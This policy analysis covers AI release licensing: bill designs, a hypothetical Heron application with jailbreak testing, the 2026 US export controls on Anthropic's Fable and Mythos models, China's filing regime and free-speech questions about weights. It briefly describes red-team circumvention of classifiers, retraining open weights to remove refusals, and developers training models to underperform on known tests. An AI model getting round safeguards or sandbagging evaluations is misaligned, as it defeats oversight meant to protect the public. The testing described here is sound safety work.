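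With only a deployment license, a developer can start training without approval, but it may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that it cannot sell. A training license lets officials raise objections before the developer spends that money. However, the license also makes the developer reveal its plans early and can leave rented chips idle while it waits for approval. The public benefits because officials can require good security before there is a model worth stealing.

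A company could use a model internally without releasing it, for example by giving it to thousands of its own programmers or letting it run experiments. The Romney bill and the evaluation bill both define deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so their restrictions on deployment would not cover internal use. Extending the license requirement to internal use would close that gap, but it could also require developers to seek permission for ordinary research, including some of the tests that officials want to see.

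Both bills count hosted access and open-weight release as deployment. The Center for AI Policy's bill also requires a separate permit to possess a high-risk model's weights. Each of its permits covers only a particular model, group of users or collection of hardware. Thezvi worries that developers would have to keep applying for new permits as they made routine changes.

### What does the developer have to prove?

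In Salvador's plan, the developer first submits a training application that describes the model's design and data, the planned number of operations, the security measures, and the intended users. The developer also forecasts the model's capabilities at several checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. If a checkpoint is much more capable than forecast, officials learn that the developer does not understand its model as well as it claimed.

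While training continues, the agency lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment for each one to show that the model meets it. The completed file resembles an engineering safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Carpenter and Ezell observe that in drug regulation most of the cost to firms comes from the required experiments rather than the agency's decision. The same might be true of an AI license, since meeting even clear requirements could take months of work.

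The Romney bill would have required developers to run a government-designed test themselves and submit the results. This is quick and keeps the weights private, but a company could hide bad results. Under the evaluation bill, the Department of Energy would run a testing program, some of it classified, and could demand the model's code, training data and weights. This would give officials better evidence but expose the developer's most valuable secrets to another organization. Independent testers could do the work instead, but they would need similar access.

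Government testing also needs experts, and Smith notes that they are mostly in industry and universities. The Romney bill authorized $50 million for its new office. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, though AI officials would have far fewer companies to supervise.

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose testers try 200 times to get past a model's safeguards and fail every time. The true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A developer that had to show a rate below 0.1 percent would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row. If the government instead had to show that the rate was above 0.1 percent, the 200 failures would give it no grounds to refuse a license.

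Even 3,000 attempts would prove little if real attackers were more inventive than the testers. A developer can meet a numerical standard like this but cannot prove that a model has no dangerous abilities, so a law that demanded such proof would in practice ban the model.

### How long can officials take?

The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide, a drug sold mainly abroad, had caused birth defects. A deadline protects an applicant only if the law specifies what happens when officials miss it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overloaded office will let through models it has not examined, but if it counts as refusal, the developer suffers for the government's delay.

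The Romney bill gave officials 90 days to review a model but did not expressly require developers to wait for the result. It prohibited deployment only after an official had ruled against the model, and left further timing rules to the Commerce Department. If officials missed the deadline, nothing in the bill itself would have stopped the release. The Center for AI Policy's bill gives its panels 60 days, though according to thezvi, the bill also anticipates that the agency may lack the capacity to meet that limit.

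If officials prohibited a model under the Romney bill, they had to explain why. The developer could then ask for another review, which officials had to finish within 90 days, and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 more. A developer that used every stage and filed each request immediately could still wait 280 days, including the first review and five days for notice after each of the two reviews, and a competitor might release a better model in that time.

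The Center for AI Policy would send license applications to three randomly chosen judges, and companies could appeal to a fixed board and then to the courts. Thezvi objects that giving companies several chances makes a wrong approval more likely, which he considers worse than a wrong refusal. But without an independent appeal, a developer has little protection against a wrong refusal, and speech law may require court review anyway.

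### What happens after approval?

Approval can come with conditions. Smith suggests requiring developers to monitor what users ask and what the model answers, which would affect users' privacy. The Center for AI Policy's bill would let officials require insurance, which partly answers Shavell's concern about firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. But insurance could be expensive or impossible to buy for risks that insurers don't know how to price.

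Officials also have to enforce the conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. An AI agency that approved models on the promise of later tests could face the same problem, particularly if developers had already moved on to newer models.

Developers will want to update their models, so a license has to distinguish minor corrections from changes that need a new application. A line that is too strict delays security repairs, while a loose one lets a company get approval for one model and gradually turn it into another. The agency may also suspend or revoke a license when new dangers appear. Salvador argues that any regulator with the power to order recalls already controls releases in practice, since a company gains little by launching a product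 that officials will immediately withdraw.

The penalties vary widely. The Romney bill allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might treat the fine as a business expense. The evaluation bill makes $1 million a day the minimum, which could bankrupt a small developer over a paperwork dispute.

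Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, training a model after officials refuse a permit would be a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. According to thezvi, working on a frontier model without ever applying would bring only six months to a year. A developer that expected a refusal would therefore have a reason not to apply.

### An application from start to finish

Suppose a hypothetical company, Larkspur, wants to train a model called Heron under a hypothetical federal law. The law follows Salvador's stages, puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives officials 90 days to decide whether to approve a release.

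On February 1, 2027, Larkspur reports that Heron will need 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold. It files its training application on March 1 and rents a data center from March 15 for $2 million a day. Inspectors find that too many employees can copy the weights. Larkspur restricts access, and the agency authorizes training on April 30. Training starts on May 3. The data center performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run should take about 87 days.

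On June 15 a checkpoint performs much better on network-attack tests than Larkspur had forecast, so the company has to pause training. It resumes a week later, after the agency adds a requirement that Heron's safeguards block at least 99.9 percent of attempts to get help with an attack. Training ends on August 5.

Larkspur spends eight weeks testing the model and submits its results. The agency accepts the file on October 1, which sets a deadline of December 30. All of Larkspur's 500 attempts to get past the safeguards failed, but that rules out only success rates above about 0.6 percent. Government testers make 3,000 more attempts, and nine succeed. Larkspur adds a second filter, and the next 3,000 all fail. On December 17 the agency approves Heron on these conditions:

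- Larkspur may offer only hosted access, from the data center that inspectors have checked.
- For the first 60 days, only 200 organizations that defend computer networks may use the model.
- Larkspur must report serious misuse within 72 hours.
- Any retraining that improves Heron's performance on the network-attack tests requires a new application.
- The agency may suspend access if the safeguards fail.

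The public can use Heron from February 15, 2028. Licensing delayed Larkspur by seven weeks before training, one week during it and eleven weeks for review, then limited sales for two months. The idle data center alone cost $112 million. The eleven-week review also used up most of the three-month lead that Epoch AI found the best models had, on average, over open-weight ones.

### If the developer wants to publish the weights

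Now suppose that on January 10, 2028, Larkspur also applies to publish Heron's weights, and the agency accepts the file the same day. Officials have until April 9 to decide. They disregard the filters that led the agency to approve Heron in December, because users could remove them. When government testers retrain Heron to stop refusing requests, it helps with network attacks again.

Larkspur could not enforce December's conditions on downloaded copies either. Thezvi argues that open-weight models cannot meet most of the deployment criteria in the Center for AI Policy's bill, so high-risk ones would logically have to be illegal. But the bill forbids automatic refusal and directs officials to weigh the benefits of open development against the difficulty of removing a dangerous model from circulation.

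Instead of permanently banning publication, the agency could therefore postpone it until software companies have fixed the weaknesses that Heron can find, or approve a less capable version. Larkspur would keep its income from hosted access in the meantime, but outside researchers could not examine or adapt the full model on their own machines.

Larkspur might reply that a foreign developer has already published an equally dangerous model, so releasing Heron would add little risk. That argument would have failed under the Romney bill if the foreign model was also above the threshold, because the bill's baseline was what a person could do without any covered frontier model. A law could instead use everything already available to the public as the baseline. That would improve Larkspur's chance of approval, but one careless release abroad would weaken the case for refusing every similar model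 afterwards.

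## Where do governments already control releases?

The United States has no law like the one Larkspur had to obey. In 2026, however, an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and a government request led OpenAI to limit the release of another. China permanently requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the public. The UK government tests models before release, but only if their developers agree.

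| Date in 2026 | What American officials did | Was it binding on the developer? | Authority given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos | No formal order reported | None reported |
| June 2 | Told agencies to design a voluntary review of new models | No | The president's power to direct agencies |
| June 12 | Required a license before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Yes | Export-control law |
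| June 26 | Exempted approved organizations that use Mythos 5 | The rest of the June 12 order stayed in force | Export-control law |
| June 26 | Had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group | No, it was a request | None reported |
| June 30 | Withdrew the license requirement for both Anthropic models | No longer | Export-control law |
| July 8 | Reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | No formal order reported | None reported |
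| Early August | Finished the review framework without publishing it | Officially voluntary | The June 2 order |

### The White House objects to wider access to Mythos

By late April about 50 organizations, including the National Security Agency, could use Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more, but the White House told the company it disagreed, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relied on an anonymous official's remarks to Bloomberg. Officials were worried about security. They also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports.

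Some headlines described the plan as blocked, but none of these accounts mentions a formal order or a statute. The objection did not last, and by early June about 200 firms had access, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Officials may have agreed to the expansion, since Anthropic had said it was discussing additional users with the government.

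Anthropic had already refused to let the military use its models without conditions, and the Defense Department had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. This conflict made it harder for outsiders to tell whether later decisions about Anthropic were really about security.

### The executive order of June 2

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, set up a voluntary 30-day government review of frontier AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, and a draft that Trump abandoned in May would have allowed 90 days for it.

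The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the NSA would decide which models had crossed it, and the order calls these "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

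- ask the government whether an unfinished model was covered
- give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to "other trusted partners"
- work with officials to choose those partners

Under the text, the 30 days come before the first outside partners get the model, although many news reports described them as a wait before public release. The public could wait considerably longer if the developer gave those partners early access, as Larkspur did with Heron.

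Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's later actions starkly contradict this provision. A developer who had read the provision would not have expected those actions. But the disclaimer limits only one section of the order, and another section preserves every power that agencies already had under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore still use its export powers without breaching the order.

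The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order did not define a covered frontier model or provide new funding, and that a voluntary review would miss any developer that declined to take part. Days after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. If so, outsiders lost one of the few ways to check the government's judgment of a model.

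### The export controls of June 12

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners for defending computer networks. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. An administration official told Axios that the government had pressed Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026).

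At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a license before exporting either model to any country or providing it to a "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter came with a threat of prosecution. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government.

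Lutnick did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality immediately. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became available.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. It had never used one to keep a product from every foreigner.

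Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the other lets it require a license when a product might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared Anthropic's models would reach such users. The license requirement applied to Canadian programmers as well as Chinese intelligence officers, although this concern justifies it much less for the programmers.

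Members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the consultation and public-notice steps in the emerging-technology law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review. He said "is-informed" letters did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

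### How dangerous was the Amazon finding?

Kessler was asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He testified that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He said CAISI did this kind of assessment, but the government did not publish its analysis.

Anthropic disputed the danger, saying in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same weaknesses in later tests. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the weaknesses, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. One of those models was Kimi K2.7,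 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which American export controls could not realistically keep out of China.

Anthropic ran these tests and had a strong interest in the result. If the results are right, foreigners gained almost nothing from the method Amazon found. Officials could still worry that someone would find a better one, because Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Anthropic itself expected researchers to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But this worry applies to every well-guarded model, and Anthropic argued that withdrawing models for this reason would stop almost all new releases.

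### How the models came back

On June 26 Lutnick allowed organizations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 without a license. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and kept the right to change the list "at any time".

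He withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30 in a second letter, which Cyber Security News quotes in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, compared with the three days Fable 5 had been on sale before they began.

Anthropic made one technical change, training a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, it is harder to understand why the government had kept Fable off the market.

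The company also made four promises to the government:

- early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- prompt information about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- help in developing a voluntary standard for the whole industry

Anthropic presented these promises as partly a continuation of earlier cooperation. Lutnick's June 26 letter had mentioned a commitment to work with the government on releases, so the promises probably helped end the dispute, but neither side has described them as a formal condition for ending it. Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

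After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5, although it no longer legally needed a license to give them access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

### A customer sues, then withdraws

Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology startup, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports. Its product depended on Fable 5, and some of its employees worked in Canada. Legion claimed that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the export-control statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order.

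A central question was whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a company can "export" technology by releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. But a person who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown notes that the department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

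The government's best reply is that access to a model could gradually give away some of its technology through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, as the Stanford group did to imitate ChatGPT. Harvard Law Review questions this reply because the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

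Legion made no First Amendment claim, according to the news outlet SAN, and did not directly ask the court to decide whether the order was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It did rely on a sanctions-law exemption for "informational materials", which serves some of the same values as the First Amendment. SAN compares the dispute with the encryption cases of the 1990s.

The court never ruled on the other questions either. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports. The government had withdrawn the license requirement without giving up its claim that it could impose one. A control that lasts less than three weeks may often end before a judge can decide whether it was lawful, so a future control could also end without a ruling.

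### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but it began with a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news".

According to SAN, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked for the limit. Lutnick also pressed Altman to get approval from other agencies before even a limited launch. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' names with the government, but SAN, citing The Guardian, describes officials "approving access customer by customer". Wingrove and Metz also report that the government approved the partners.

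OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and said such reviews were not sustainable. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given a broad launch the "green light", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. The limit had lasted 12 days.

None of these accounts identifies a law that required OpenAI to wait. But two weeks earlier Anthropic had reportedly refused a similar request and then received an order backed by a threat of prosecution. Anthropic's experience plausibly influenced OpenAI, although OpenAI may also have shared some of the government's concerns. The law on informal pressure may treat a request as an order if officials back it with a threat.

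By late June, both companies, the developers most affected, were urging the administration to replace these case-by-case decisions with a written process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a transparent and fair procedure.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

In late July it was still unclear which models the White House's new review framework would cover, how the review would work, or whether it would really be voluntary (Hess 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that officials would meet with companies the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say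 who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Outsiders know about the framework's contents only through leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) repeats an Axios report based on three unnamed sources. They said the framework covers advanced closed models and exempts open-source ones. Officials would examine each model in a secure environment for 30 days, during which the developer's own employees could make only limited use of it.

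If the leaks are accurate, the framework limits use by the developer's own employees, which the two Senate bills did not, but exempts open models, which are the hardest to control after release. The exemption may protect small developers and researchers, but it is hard to justify based on danger alone.

Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan argues that secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules, since officials mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the administration had not released the framework. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not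 establish which models it covered or who had access to it.

The administration may have good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn which methods officials fear most. But these reasons do not apply to deadlines, the right to appeal, or the rules for choosing trusted partners, so the administration could publish those and keep the test questions classified.

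### Has voluntary review become licensing?

Lee (2026) published *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* in June, when GPT-5.6 was waiting for approval. After the August framework, Adam Conner made the same argument in an article for the Center for American Progress, saying that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together did. Conner also wrote the October list of open questions, so his article and that list are not independent assessments.

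The administration says its framework is voluntary. A Commerce Department spokesman described two weeks of talks with Anthropic as a way to protect national security while keeping America ahead in AI. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, but he expected further rules on frontier models. Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

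The label fits GPT-5.6 well because OpenAI waited for approval that no known law required. The June 12 order went further by expressly requiring a license, though only for foreign users. The April objection to Mythos is weaker evidence because the number of users soon grew anyway.

Kessler's testimony also bears on how voluntary the framework is. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A developer that hears this will probably not treat the review as optional. The threat could influence companies even if officials never carry it out, though two short episodes do not prove that every developer now waits for permission.

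The system protects developers less than most of the licensing bills would. Unlike a developer under the Romney bill, Anthropic had no deadline to rely on in June. It also had no published standard for what would satisfy the government. Both cases still ended sooner than a full review under the bill might have.

### China's assessment and filing system

China requires companies to file with a regulator before launching some generative AI services to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.

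Chinese law calls this a filing, but in practice it works much like a license. Officials examine the application and can send it back, and companies wait for them to accept it before launching a chatbot to the public. The requirement does not cover training, research or internal use if the company offers nothing to the public, so it applies at a later stage than the permits that the Center for AI Policy proposed.

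A company applies through the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the documents before the national office does. The application includes:

- a report on the company's own security assessment
- the service agreement for users
- the rules for the workers who label training data
- the list of blocked keywords
- the questions that the company used to test the model

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed targets for the assessment in a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The main targets in the 2024 document were:

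| What the company checks | Target |
|---|---|
| Training data | People read at least 4,000 samples and find at least 96 percent acceptable |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries |
| General test questions | At least 1,000 drawn from a bank of 2,000, with at least 90 percent of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 drawn from a bank of 500, with at least 95 percent refused |
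| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 drawn from a bank of 500, with no more than 5 percent refused |

These are much clearer than anything the American government has published about its own review. A company can run the tests and see whether it meets the numbers. But it can't be sure which answers will count as acceptable, and officials also put questions to the models. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months.

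Much of the system concerns political content. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, the first eight of which are classed as violations of "core socialist values". These include inciting people to overthrow the state, damaging the country's image and promoting separatism, along with terrorism, violence and obscenity. The keyword list must have at least 200 entries for each of these eight risks, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination. The remaining risks concern commercial misconduct, the rights of other people, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The document has no separate category for hacking or biological weapons, the dangers that most concern American supporters of licensing.

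The regulator expects a model to answer some questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company cannot comply by making its model refuse every political question. The model has to discuss these subjects in a way that officials accept. Such limits can also reach users abroad through the model's weights, as they did with DeepSeek's R1.

The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. An app that only connects to a model already on the list can usually use a simpler local registration. These numbers show that the system has not prevented a large AI industry from developing, but they are little help in judging how strict it is. The CAC lists the services that pass but not those that fail or never apply, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate.

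China's system is good evidence that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before launch, but much weaker evidence that these examinations prevent catastrophes, since they mostly test for other things. An American license limited to hacking and weapons would have a very different purpose, but officials who could refuse a release would still have some of the same power over what models say.

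### Voluntary testing in the UK

The UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel a developer to provide a model or stop its release. It tests the models that companies choose to share, and the companies decide what to do about the results. Anthropic included the institute among the groups that spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards before the June launch. The institute also publishes some of its findings, as it did for Mythos Preview.

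A developer that disliked the institute's findings could still release its model, or refuse the institute access to its next one. The institute also depends on American companies that now have to satisfy their own government. Conner notes that it is unclear whether the unpublished American framework prevents these companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British officials could lose early access without any change in British law.

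## Are AI models protected speech?

Legion did not make a First Amendment claim in its lawsuit over Fable 5, but some commentators have. CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026) called the June export controls an unambiguous violation of the First Amendment, arguing that code is speech, AI models are code, and AI models are therefore speech.

Both premises are open to challenge. The first relies on a ruling about a program that a person wrote for other people to read, and the court later withdrew that ruling. The second treats a model as a single thing, but a developer produces research papers about it, source code to train and run it, weights, and outputs for users. Courts could protect some of these and not others.

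### Papers and source code

A paper that explains how to train a model is speech in the ordinary sense, and a law requiring scientists to get a license to publish it would be a prior restraint. The documents in which developers set out the values they want a model to follow are probably speech too. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating their contents raises First Amendment problems. Most licensing proposals cover neither, although the international system that Barnett describes would restrict some research.

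Two American appeals courts considered whether source code, the human-readable text of a program, is speech. The cases concerned encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. In the 1990s the US government required a license to export encryption software because it feared that foreign armies and terrorists would use it to hide their communications. Posting a program on a website that foreigners could open counted as exporting it.

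Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license for the program, a version in English prose, and a paper about the method. After he sued, the department dropped its claim over the paper. President Clinton then moved the licensing of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. Thirty years later, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic.

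In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit federal appeals panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without telling anybody anything. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine follows. She also rejected the idea that "one drop" of function cancels the protection for whatever the code expresses. She added that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech.

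The facts of the case favored Bernstein. Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until somebody added a missing component. He had written it partly to show that the export rules were absurd, since they controlled encryption programs but not the common mathematical functions from which anyone could build one. The rules covered only exports, but this made no difference because Bernstein also had a right to address foreign readers.

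Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she left object code undecided because the case contained no evidence about how cryptographers use it to express ideas. The license was unlawful because it applied directly to scientific expression and gave officials almost unlimited discretion without adequate safeguards. Officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit did not apply once they referred an application to the president, and no court could review the final decision.

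Judge T.G. Nelson dissented because he thought source code was mainly a tool. Most people who download an encryption program want to keep their messages secret, and very few of them read the code. He accepted that Bernstein might still win a narrower claim about his own academic work.

In September 1999 most of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case with a larger panel, and their order, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she ruled for the government in 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing (a sufficient personal stake) to challenge the new rules. Other courts still cite the withdrawn opinion for its reasoning,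 although it is not binding.

The other case left a binding precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. Officials decided that four of his five programs needed a license. They also said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a license for the same chapter in electronic form.

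In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. It said that a program's function does not remove this protection, but that judges should consider function when they decide whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate. The court did not decide whether the export rules Junger challenged were constitutional. The government had just amended them, so the court sent the case back for a trial judge to examine the new version.

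Junger's case binds federal trial courts in four states, and its holding covers only source code. A developer that wants to publish the source code it used to train a model therefore has a good claim to protection. But that code alone will not reproduce a frontier model, so officials mainly want to control the weights.

### Are weights instructions or expression?

Rozenshtein (2024), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the encryption cases do not help a developer that wants to publish weights. The judges in those cases protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and hardly anyone uses weights that way. A programmer can follow the source code of a toy model, but even an expert learns nothing from reading its weights and has to run the model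 or analyze it with other software. People mostly share weights so that computers can run them. Rozenshtein concludes that weights resemble object code and that the First Amendment does not ordinarily protect their distribution.

The reasoning in Junger's case is an obstacle for Rozenshtein, because weights can teach researchers something about models. He answers with an example from Orin Kerr, another legal scholar. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it to somebody and let them take it apart. If that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech, because everything conveys information about itself.

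Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, thinks it is a mistake to class weights as algorithms. An algorithm gives a computer instructions, whereas weights are the data it works on. In a large language model (LLM), the kind behind most chatbots, this data represents patterns in an enormous collection of writing. That writing is speech, and the developer decides what goes into the collection and how much each part counts. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

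Paradis compares these decisions to an editor's. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive activity, and he sees no reason why turning the compilation into weights should remove the protection. He concludes that laws about the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

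Paradis also has a good answer to the objection that nobody can read weights. The marks on a compact disc are unreadable too, but they can hold a protected song. However, unlike a disc, which plays the song the musicians recorded, a model gives each user different text, most of which nobody at the company has thought about. Paradis admits that weights are much further from their source material than a recording is and generally do not convey a particular idea, but he replies that the Supreme Court has not required speech to do so.

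The step from the training text to the model is weaker, because something made from speech is not always speech. A keyboard manufacturer could use the same texts to decide where to put the most common letters, but nobody would call the keyboard speech. Developers also improve models by rewarding them for completing tasks, such as repairing a program. A model's ability to break into networks may come more from this training than from anyone's choice of texts.

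Lawyers disagree about which part of an AI model deserves more protection. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights. Paradis would give the weights the strongest protection and let the government regulate most algorithms more freely, because those algorithms only tell a computer how to do something.

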